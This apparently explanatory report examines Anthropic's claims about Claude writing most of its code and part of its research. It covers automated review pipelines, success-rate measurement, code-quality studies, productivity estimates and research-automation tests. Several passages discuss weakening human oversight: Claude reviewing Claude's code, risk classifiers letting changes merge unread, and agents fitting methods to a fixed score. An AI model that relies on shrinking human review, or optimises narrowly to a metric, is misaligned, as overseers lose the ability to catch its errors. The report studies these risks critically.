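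Once Claude has a goal, it repeatedly edits and tests the code. In the customer sessions, it took about ten actions per instruction on average, such as reading a file or running a command. When Claude thinks it has finished, it runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the first agent's conversation, so the reviewer doesn't inherit the first agent's assumptions.

Anthropic's June report describes a case where this loop ran for about two hours. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The engineer had decided that the problem was worth investigating and chosen what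 Claude could access, but hadn't told it where to look.

Anthropic says the job would normally have taken two to three days. With eight-hour days, that makes Claude 8 to 12 times as fast. The report doesn't say who made the estimate, and no engineer did the same job without Claude for comparison. Anthropic also chose the example, so it shows what Claude can do but may not be typical.

In the other, much larger case, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing Claude estimated that a person would have needed four years. At 220 working days a year, that is 1.1 days per fix, which seems plausible for bugs in unfamiliar code. But Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the four years measure the size of the job, not the time Claude saved. The fall in errors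 is better evidence that the code worked, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how long a person would take.

Opening a pull request starts another round of checks. A failed test blocks the merge. Several Claude agents search for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on whether each bug is real, and the bugs that pass the vote appear as comments. A separate security review also runs, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. An agent often handles the comments too. Osmani (2026) says in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that team members may return to their pull requests and find that an agent has already fixed the problems a reviewer found.

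When Anthropic released this reviewer to customers in March, it was already using it on nearly all of its own pull requests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. The reviewer found something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50. It once flagged a single changed line that would have stopped a service from authenticating its users, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This suggests that the comments are rarely wrong, provided engineers mark the ones that are, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer misses.

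In March, Anthropic said that the tool wouldn't approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". But by October, the Claude Code team was using a classifier, a program that sorts changes by risk, to decide whether a change needs approval from two people, one, or none. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. If the author asked Claude for the change, perhaps no one else has read it.

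Other parts of the company also sort code by risk. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, and that people check a sample of the automated approvals. Anthropic also logs and monitors what its agents do.

Wu said that even when people review a change, they mostly skim it for design flaws and obvious problems, and assume that the code works. The author is responsible for everything else, including bugs that appear after release. Otherwise, she said, junior engineers could open many pull requests and leave senior engineers to find out whether anyone had tested them.

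After approval, the change enters a queue, where the tests run again on the latest version of the code. Once it merges, Anthropic's employees normally use it first and customers get it in stages. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems, and can switch the feature off or undo ("revert") the change. Reverted code probably still counts towards Claude's share, because it has already merged.

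### How often Claude succeeds

Anthropic's main evidence that the code works is the success rate of its staff's Claude Code sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Over the past year, staff also corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often.

A Claude model judges these sessions. It counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. This method could overstate the success rate in several ways. Claude may fail to recognize a mistake when judging the session, just as it did when writing the code. If the engineer doesn't notice the mistake either, nobody corrects it, and the session looks like a success. A bug that appears a month later isn't in the session. As engineers come to trust Claude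 and read less of its code, they will probably correct it less, so the success rate could rise even if the code doesn't improve.

The success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. In the study of customers' sessions, a model judged that users in software-related jobs at least partly succeeded in 89% of the sessions that changed code. Only 34% were a "verified success", meaning the model judged the session fully successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Many of the others probably succeeded too, since people who have what they need often stop without saying so. Anthropic's internal measure is stricter than partial success, but its definition doesn't require hard evidence.

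The 76% is therefore an uncertain estimate of how often Claude gets an open-ended task right. The 50-point increase is more convincing than the 76% itself, because a judge that was equally lenient every month would have inflated the early rates too. Less careful supervision or a change in the tasks might explain part of the increase, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it, because Claude was also improving quickly on public benchmarks that use automated tests, not a judge, to check whether code works.

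### Whether the code is as good as a person's

Code that works can still be hard for the next engineer to understand or extend, and the June report relies on staff opinion to judge this. It says many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code at Anthropic in late 2025 and roughly as good by the time of the report, though they didn't all agree. A highlighted sentence elsewhere in the report omits the disagreement and states as fact that the code is roughly as good. The report doesn't give the number of employees who held each view or include a comparison in which engineers rated code without knowing who had written it.

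Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third of them would have been a real gain. But the test can't show that Claude is a better reviewer than a person, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught before release, and Claude might have missed many of those.

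A Claude reviewer may be especially likely to miss Claude's own mistakes. Clinton argues that giving several agents narrow jobs keeps them from sharing biases and blind spots. The software developer paddo objects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026) that every AI reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. A fresh context removes what an agent picked up during the conversation, but not what it learned in training. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them (57%). These changes all come from one developer's projects, and another Claude review might have found some of the same bugs. Claude might also find just as many bugs in changes that the second model had passed.

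The Claude Code team's record of reverts is more encouraging. Between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests it merged more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen. For example, reverting 5% of 1,000 pull requests means 50 reverts, while reverting 3% of 2,000 means 60. The share could also have fallen because the team more often switched off a faulty feature or merged a correction instead of reverting the change. Still, if Claude's code were getting much worse as people read less of it, the share would probably have gone up.

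### Quality in public code

Researchers outside Anthropic have compared AI-written and human code in public projects. In one of the broadest studies, Mao and colleagues found AI-generated code through programmers' comments. They matched 36,855 AI-generated functions and similar pieces of code, and 7,471 whole AI-generated files, with human code in the same language from the same projects. The human code was usually of similar length and predated the project's first known use of AI.

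| Measure | AI-generated code | Human code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicated lines | 14.3% | 27.6% |
| Security and defect alerts per 1,000 lines | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| High-risk alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The alerts come from CodeQL, a program that scans code for patterns associated with flaws. An alert is not always a real flaw, and around half of them in both groups were about unused or ineffective code, which is usually harmless. The two groups were almost equal in high-risk alerts, which matter more, but AI-generated code had more of these in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python.

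AI and human code differed little in their first week, but after 30 and 90 days developers had changed the AI code more often and were slightly more likely to have made a follow-up fix. A small part of the AI code accounted for most of this extra work. The comparison may be unfair to AI, because Mao and colleagues took the human code from periods when the project's size was stable, and developers probably change less of everything in such periods.

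*Will It Survive?* (2026), a study of code by agents, followed 648,959 lines added to 215 projects in 2,794 merged pull requests. At any given time, a still-unchanged line by an agent was about 17% less likely to be changed next than one by a human in the same project. The figure weights every pull request equally so that a few enormous ones don't decide the result. Code by one agent, Devin, showed no clear difference from human code over the whole period.

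*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes earlier work that is less favourable to AI. Reports by the analytics company GitClear suggested that developers revise AI-assisted code more often. Another study found that human commits were more likely than those of any agent to keep all their added lines, although the differences were small. The studies disagree partly because they followed code for different periods, from days or weeks to months, and used different rules to decide whether a line was still the same line. Survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality, since developers may leave a line alone because it works well or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

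A more direct approach is to trace bugs from their fixes back to the changes that introduced them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) did this and concluded that agents' pull requests didn't carry a higher risk of bugs than human ones. The share of agents' pull requests that introduced bugs fell over time, which the paper attributes partly to better models. Some of that decline may not be real, though, because people have had less time to find the bugs in newer code.

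Overall, these studies give little reason to think that AI-written code is much worse than human code once a project has accepted it, but they are a poor guide to Anthropic's code. Most of the code in Mao and colleagues' sample came from general-purpose models, and none of it is newer than 2025. Studies of pull requests mostly cover agents other than Claude Code, because its users tend to leave traces in commits instead. Khosravani and Mockus found that counting pull requests misses 79% of the Claude Code adopters they had identified from commits.

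Anthropic also has newer models, experienced engineers and far more automated checking than most public projects, all of which should make its code better. But few public projects merge code nearly as fast, and a process that works for a dozen changes a day may fail at thousands. Outside users can also read a public project's code and report problems, while only Anthropic can inspect most of its own code.

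### When people can't read all the code

Anthropic can get more code from Claude by running more agents, but more human review requires hiring people or taking their time from other work. Anthropic said in its June report that review had already become a bottleneck, an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slow parts of a process limit the speed of the whole. The pressure then grew quickly. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day as of September. The second figure may be a peak rather than an average. The company's chart, reproduced in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), peaks at 30,401 on 9 September and shows about 17,000 a day earlier that month.

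At that rate, even a quick review of every change would take many people. If a person spends five minutes on each, reviewing 2,500 changes a day takes 208 hours, or the full working day of 26 people. Reviewing 30,000 a day would take more than 310 people doing nothing else. Five minutes may be enough for the five-line repair to the export button, but not for a change of 1,000 lines.

Other companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that at Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the lines in each change by 106%, so each developer's colleagues had roughly three times as many lines to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review. Woodruff (2026) argues in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that developers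 can't read code as fast as AI now produces it, and cites as support a study by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton of work records from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

vLLM and SGLang, two public projects that make software for running AI models, seem to have avoided the worst of this. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, counted 33,228 merged pull requests in the two projects. vLLM's monthly total grew from 38 in 2023 to an average of 797 since the start of 2025, yet half of the recent pull requests merged within about a day. But the number of contributors also grew steadily, which probably gave vLLM more reviewers, and an average company can't recruit volunteers this way. The figures also leave out pull requests that had not merged, including any still waiting for a reviewer.

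The Claude Code team's answer is to save human attention for the riskiest changes. This makes sense if the checks catch routine mistakes and the classifier can tell which changes are risky. But review was meant to find bugs and also, according to Wang, to build a shared understanding of the codebase. A colleague who reviews the export button's repair learns how the application names its files and can help when something else breaks there, but no colleague learns this if Claude both writes and reviews the repair.

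InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. That was probably true of most large codebases before AI. It would be a bigger change if nobody understood some parts at all. Wu said that Anthropic still expected engineers to understand every line their agents write, at least for now, because otherwise the company could have security flaws it didn't know about and would respond more slowly to incidents. It is hard to see how engineers can keep meeting that expectation if the number of changes keeps growing much faster than the number of engineers.

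The loss would matter most when Claude can't fix a problem or has misunderstood it. Someone then has to understand the code to repair it or to notice that Claude's tests check the wrong thing. One employee quoted in the June report described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

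## What eight times as much code says about productivity

Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that a typical engineer at Anthropic merged each day grew eightfold. By the third quarter, it was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", but still takes it as a sign that work is speeding up. The true gain is the extra useful work a person completes in the same time because of AI. It depends mostly on how much of the job was coding to begin with and how useful the extra code is.

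### The chart behind the figure

The eightfold figure is the last bar of a chart that starts in the second quarter of 2021. Each bar shows the lines merged per engineer per day in one quarter, relative to 2024. After four level years, the approximate heights are:

| Quarter | Merged code per engineer (2024 = 1) | Growth since the previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.2 | 20% |
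| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.9 | 27% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | 32% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | 132% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 38% |

Almost half of the rise came in one step at the start of 2026, when agents began to work alone for much longer.

The bars are averages over engineers, with extreme values capped. For example, ten engineers might each have merged 100 lines a day in 2024. If nine of them still do, but the tenth now runs a team of agents that merges 7,100, the average rises eightfold to 800. With a cap of 1,000 lines per engineer, the average would be only 190. A cap therefore makes it less likely that a few people or a few enormous changes account for the whole rise, but it doesn't guarantee that the median engineer merges eight times as much as before.

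Anthropic gives two baselines for the eightfold figure. The opening of its report compares today's output with "2021-2025", while the discussion of the chart compares it with 2024. They can't both be exact. If output was 1 until the end of 2024 and averaged about 1.8 in 2025, the average for 2021–2025 is a little under 1.2, and the second quarter of 2026 is about seven times that. The opening sentence probably refers to the years before the growth began. Kwa takes the baseline to be 2021–2024, which also gives eight because output hardly changed in those years.

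The number of pull requests has grown less than the number of lines. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reports that engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day as they took up Claude Code. Anthropic calls pull requests an incomplete measure, but a close proxy for what engineering teams care about, such as shipping features. If the 67% describes the end of 2025, when engineers were merging 2.5 times as many lines, the average pull request had become about 1.5 times as long. That may mean that engineers took on bigger jobs or that Claude used more code for the same ones.

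### From 8 to 45 in one quarter

The 45-fold figure comes from a sentence in the S-1, quoted by Europa Press, in which Anthropic compares average daily volume in the three months to 30 September 2026 with the average for the whole of 2024. The baseline is therefore the same as the chart's. If the measure is also the same, output per engineer rose 5.6-fold from one quarter to the next, doubling about every five weeks. Between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026, it had doubled about every five and a half months.

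A break that sharp could come from a change in the measure. The sentence in the filing refers to the "volume" of code and mentions neither lines nor a cap on outliers. Dropping the cap could raise the average a great deal. In the example of the ten engineers, the average rises from 190 to 800 without anyone merging an extra line. Anthropic could also have counted more of its code as part of the codebase, or fewer of its staff as engineers.

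Still, most of the jump is probably real. Anthropic's separate count of merged changes, which doesn't depend on how long each change is, rose by a similar factor. If that count grew steadily from 2,500 a day in May to 17,000 a day in early September, the third-quarter average would be roughly five times the May level. The count covers the whole company, so growth per engineer was lower if Anthropic hired many engineers over the summer. Longer changes or a looser definition might account for the rest of the jump.

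Real growth in merged code is not the same as growth in useful work, and Anthropic appears to have told investors so. According to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), the company stresses that the figure measures the volume of code and doesn't represent an equivalent gain in engineering productivity. The article's headline nevertheless mistakenly presents the figure as a productivity gain, with wording that translates as "with 45x greater productivity".

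Code per engineer also becomes a less informative measure as agents do more on their own. When a scheduled agent fixes something no engineer asked it to fix, its lines are added to the total, but the number of engineers stays the same. Code per engineer can then grow simply because Anthropic runs more agents, just as a factory's output per worker grows when it installs more machines.

### Whether people write less code than before

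Because total output has grown so much, Claude's high share doesn't mean that people type less code than in 2024. The third-quarter figures leave even more lines over than those for the second quarter:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged code per engineer (2024 = 1) | 8 | 45 |
| Claude's share | 80% | 90% |
| Lines attributed to Claude | 6.4 | 40.5 |
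| All other lines | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Share at which all other lines would equal the 2024 total | 87.5% | 97.8% |

It is hard to believe that people wrote all of the 4.5 for the third quarter. Engineers would have been typing several times as much code as they did before they had agents, at a company where one employee said in the June report that they had last written any about five months earlier. Other programs may have generated most of those lines, or Claude may have written them without the attribution procedure detecting it. Claude's share may also have been well above 90%, since Anthropic gave only a minimum. If engineers still typed half as much as in 2024, their lines would make up about 1% of the code merged in the third quarter. The growth in volume therefore suggests that people's share was much smaller than the 10% maximum implied by the filing.

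The periods in this calculation don't match exactly. The 80% is for May and the eightfold figure is for April to June, while the 90% is for September and the 45 is for July to September. Claude's share also counts every merged line, while the chart caps outliers, so the two are based on slightly different totals. Correcting for these differences would not make 4.5 a plausible amount of typing.

### Amdahl's law

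Engineers also plan, read, discuss, review and wait for results, and faster coding doesn't shorten any of that. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the same problem in 1967 for computers that split a job among many processors. In Amdahl's law, p is the fraction of the original time that goes to the part being sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

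S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If an engineer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, p is 0.4. If AI makes coding eight times faster, those 16 hours shrink to two. The other 24 hours don't change, so a week's work now takes 26 hours, and she works 40/26, or about 1.5, times as fast. If she had spent 32 hours coding, making p 0.8, those hours would shrink to four and the week's work to 12. She would then work about 3.3 times as fast.

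Speeding up coding further adds relatively little. At 45 times the speed, the first engineer's gain rises from 1.5 to 1.6 and the second's from 3.3 to 4.6. If coding took no time, they would reach 1.7 and 5.

Amdahl's law starts from the speed of coding, but Anthropic reports the amount of code. An engineer who gets through her usual mix of work 1.5 times as fast also merges 1.5 times as much code. If coding is 40% of her job and each line still needs the same planning, discussion and review, she can merge at most 1.7 times as much, however fast Claude writes. An eightfold rise therefore means that something besides coding speed has changed.

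People probably spend less time on each line, which fits what Anthropic has done with review. AI may also have sped up planning and reading. Or engineers may have moved towards tasks that take a lot of code and little thought, such as converting hundreds of old files to a new format. The first two changes would be productivity gains if the code stayed as good. Moving to easier tasks would raise the line count much more than the amount of useful work.

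Some limits remain even when AI speeds up everything an individual engineer does. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Someone has to choose among them, and choosing takes longer when there are more prototypes.

Kwa has tried to estimate the gain in a researcher's total output from the eightfold figure. He finds that if each new line is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025, the gain from coding agents alone is more than twofold in every model he considers. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

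Cobb–Douglas, a simple model that economists often use, can give a higher answer than Amdahl's 1.5 because it assumes that code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher who would once have spent a week deciding between ten designs can have Claude build all ten and keep the one that works best. If coding is 40% of the job and the other work stays the same, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of 0.4. Eight times as much code gives 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times the output.

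The estimated gain depends heavily on the condition about quality and conciseness. If Claude needs 1.83 times as many lines as a person for the same work, as Kwa roughly estimated, its part of the eightfold total shrinks from 6.4 to 3.5. With the other 1.6, the total is 5.1, and the same model then gives a gain of 1.9. The gain is smaller still if the additional code serves less important purposes.

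### What the extra code is worth

People tend to do the most useful jobs first. An engineer in 2024 who had time for only one repair out of ten would fix the broken export button. With Claude, she can also do the other nine, down to a slightly misaligned icon on a settings page that few people open. She has done ten times as many repairs, and all of them may be correct, but the benefit to users is far less than ten times as large.

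Claude or an engineer also has to keep merged code working when the software around it changes, and every extra file can contain bugs. Some of the best changes make a codebase smaller. An engineer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones has improved the codebase, yet she contributes only 50 new lines, fewer than a colleague who copies the tangled version to a second place.

The volume of code can grow much faster than its value. Anthropic notes that GitHub had about one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. It is hard to believe that programmers were producing 14 times as much useful software.

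Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code. That makes deliberate padding unlikely, since an engineer gains nothing by asking Claude for a longer version. But the total can still include correct code, written in good faith, that is of little use.

The better reply is that some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic mentions exploratory tools and cleanup that staff had long put off, such as the more than 800 API fixes of April 2026. The resulting thousandfold fall in errors is useful to the customers who were running into them.

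But the four years a person would have needed measure the effort involved, which may be quite different from the value of the work. If Anthropic wasn't willing to spend four years of an engineer's time on these errors, it presumably thought the engineer could do something more valuable. Claude then reduced the effort enough to make the repair worth doing. The benefit could be equivalent to three years of an engineer's work or to three weeks of it. Companies also misjudge such things, and one that is short of engineers may put off work that would have been worth many times the effort. So the fixes are good evidence that extra code can be valuable, but they are a weak basis for estimating its average value.

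### What Anthropic's own staff estimate

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from across its research teams about their output. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have been working on even without AI.

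A fair comparison for the poll's figure of 4 is the first quarter of 2026, when merged code was 5.8 times the 2024 level, so the gap between the two measures is smaller than the difference between 4 and 8 suggests. The poll also surveyed research teams, while the chart covers engineers.

A fourfold gain is a strong claim under Amdahl's law. AI would have to speed up at least 75% of a person's work, because otherwise the unaffected part alone would take more than a quarter of the original time. If AI made the affected part eight times faster, that part would have to be 86% of the job. A fourfold gain is possible, since staff also use Claude to run experiments and analyse the results, but faster coding alone is very unlikely to produce it.

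Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's wording or their own biases, and METR's research has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still finds the overall claim plausible and believes that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

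The respondents' estimates may be unreliable for other reasons too. Someone who has worked with Claude every day for a year has to guess how long the same project would take without it, and people easily forget how often a slow method went smoothly. They may also be out of practice, which would make work without AI slower than it was in 2024 and the gain look larger. The respondents work for the company that makes the model, which could bias their estimates.

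Anthropic's staff survey of August 2025 gave a much lower figure. On average, people said Claude made them about 50% more productive, up from about 20% a year earlier. They also estimated that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Since they used Claude in about 60% of their work, that comes to roughly a sixth of everything they did.

The survey and the poll used different questions and different groups, so the rise from 1.5 to 4 is only a rough guide to the change between them. Merged code rose roughly in parallel, from 1.9 to 5.8 times the 2024 level over the same period. Both times, staff estimated a smaller gain than the line count would suggest. This is mildly reassuring about their judgement, because people who equated the amount of code with the amount of work would have given higher answers, but staff may still have overestimated their gain.

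### METR's experiments

METR has checked developers' estimates against measured times. In the first half of 2025, it recruited 16 experienced developers to work on large open-source projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

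The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They knew their projects so well that there was little for the AI to explain, and they spent a lot of time checking and correcting what it wrote.

Early 2025 tools slowed down developers who had years of experience with the code they were working on, but that gives no reason to think that the agents of 2026 slow anyone down. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed matters more for Anthropic's poll. They thought the tools had cut their time by 20%, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19% longer, which means working 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated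 theirs by the same factor, their fourfold gain would be a 2.7-fold gain. The error need not be the same size with much better models, but an error of that size would still leave a large gain.

Kwa estimates from the same trial that developers with AI also added more code per task, even though they took longer. Anyone measuring productivity by lines of code in that trial would have concluded that AI raised it when it had fallen.

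METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers, and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

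METR considered these numbers weak evidence and thought the real gain was probably larger, because AI had become too useful for the experiment to work properly. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Lower pay than in the first trial may also have changed who joined.

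Holding back tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't change the other five, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15, or by 25%. If she holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the six left in the trial take 12 hours without AI and 11 with it, a cut of only 8%.

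Agents also make it hard to measure how much time a developer spends on each task. For example, she may start three agents on three tasks and answer her email while they run. METR concluded that it had to change the design of its experiment.

The same problems would be worse at Anthropic, where engineers run many agents at once and some have stopped writing code themselves. A trial there would require engineers to return to coding by hand for weeks, and it would cover only the projects they were still willing to do that way.

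## How much of the research Claude does

Claude could write all of Anthropic's code and still do very little of its research. Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

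Suppose a model tends to repeat itself in long answers, and a researcher decides to work on this before the other problems on her list. She suspects the training data contains too many duplicate pages, so she plans to train two small models, one on all the data and one on the data without the duplicates. Claude writes the program that removes the duplicates, then trains both models. The second model repeats itself 4% less often. She has to judge whether that is a real effect or luck, and whether it would hold for a model thousands of times larger. Choosing the problem, designing the experiment and judging the result may take most of her time, but Claude's share of merged code doesn't measure that work.

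In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers described their work similarly, listing creating hypotheses, designing and running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. They disagreed about how quickly AI would automate this work, but their predictions all focused on software tasks.

Software tasks are also easier to test, because a program either passes its checks or it doesn't. The same is true of repeating finished research. On CORE-Bench, a test in which models rerun a published paper's code and confirm its results, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. But someone else had already chosen the problem, designed the experiment and drawn the conclusion. Anthropic's June report includes three tests that come closer to measuring those parts of research.

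### Speeding up a small training program

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

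This doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train Claude 52 times as fast, and Anthropic itself warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up. How much anyone can speed up a program depends on how slow it was to begin with. For example, a program that sends data to the chip one record at a time may become ten times as fast once someone sends the records in batches. Anthropic's engineers have presumably removed waste like that from their real training code already, since every wasted hour on thousands of chips is expensive. A real training run also has to keep those chips working together, which a small program may not test.

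It recommends comparing the scores with each other instead. All the models started from the same code and faced the same checks, so it is fair to conclude that Mythos Preview is far better at this task than Opus 4 was eleven months earlier. The comparison with people is less exact. A specialist with a month instead of four to eight hours might get well past fourfold, and the report doesn't say how long Claude took.

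Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment. That seems fair, but the task suits an AI system unusually well. Anthropic sets the goal, and a timer shows whether each idea worked, so Claude doesn't have to decide what is worth measuring or whether to trust the measurement.

### Supervising a stronger model

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude-powered agents did much more of the research. Anthropic gave the agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

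The measure of success has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method that trains the strong model with only the weak one's help should land somewhere between them, and its result is the share of the gap that it recovers:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

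Two human researchers working for about a week recovered roughly 23% of the gap, while the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were a score of 60% and the ceiling 80%, the researchers' method would have reached 64.6% and the agents' 79.4%.

The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working a 40-hour week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. With ten weeks instead of one, the researchers might have recovered far more than 23%. But a company can get 800 hours of work in less than a day by running 40 agents at once, and it can't hire 20 researchers overnight, so the agents' advantage is real in practice even if it partly comes from working longer.

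Anthropic writes that people's only meaningful role was setting the direction. This included choosing the problem and creating the scoring rubric, and creating a good rubric can be a large part of the work. In the example of the model that repeats itself, the researcher would have to define repetition, and a careless definition might penalize a poem for its refrain. Once the agents had a score, they could try many ideas and keep the ones that raised it.

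This approach can produce methods that work only in the setting where the agents developed them. Anthropic reports that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, as one would expect if the agents had partly fitted their method to the small experiment. People's methods often fail at larger scale too, and Anthropic doesn't say how the two researchers' method would have done. The project is therefore good evidence that Claude can run a long series of experiments towards a fixed score, but much weaker evidence that it can tell which results will matter for the next model.

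### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement more directly using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of these sessions, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour. A researcher might have spent two hours studying memory use before finding that a data file was corrupt. Anthropic showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

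The test counted how often Claude did better than a researcher who was about to go wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. The Next Web wrongly described these figures as how often Claude "matched the human's judgment", which makes it sound as if Claude usually agreed with good researchers.

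Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of moment they are in, so the chance that Claude's suggestion is better depends on how often they go wrong. If they went wrong at one decision in five, Claude's suggestion would be better at about 29% of all decisions. They would have to go wrong at 68% of decisions for Claude's suggestion to be better at half. These are rough estimates, since the 20% figure is for the models in general and the best one may have done better.

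The judge could also have distorted both results. Nobody tried Claude's suggestions, so the judge could only predict where they would have led. It also had access to how the researcher's idea had turned out. At the 129 detours, that idea had turned out badly, which may have made almost any alternative look good. At the other 127 moments, the researcher's idea had worked, which may have made Claude's suggestions look worse than they were.

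It would have been useful to show the same moments to other researchers. A colleague who hadn't spent all morning on memory use might have suggested checking the data files just as often as Claude did. Without that comparison, the 64% score doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than a person who is new to the problem. The 13-point improvement over older models does suggest that newer models are getting better, because the older ones were also new to the problem. But with 129 moments, the margin of error on each score is about eight or nine percentage points, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger.

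### The research-automation index

Those tests measure what Claude can do when Anthropic sets it a task. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of the company's daily research Claude actually does. It is the source of the estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Campbell (2026) kept the quotation marks around "leads" in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

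The term comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published that June. O*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks, but its descriptions are too broad to be much use for tracking AI research. Epoch AI therefore made its own list of more than 60 tasks, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated how far AI had automated each one on a scale from 0 to 5:

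| Automation level | What the AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Work as they did before |
| 2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of it and review everything |
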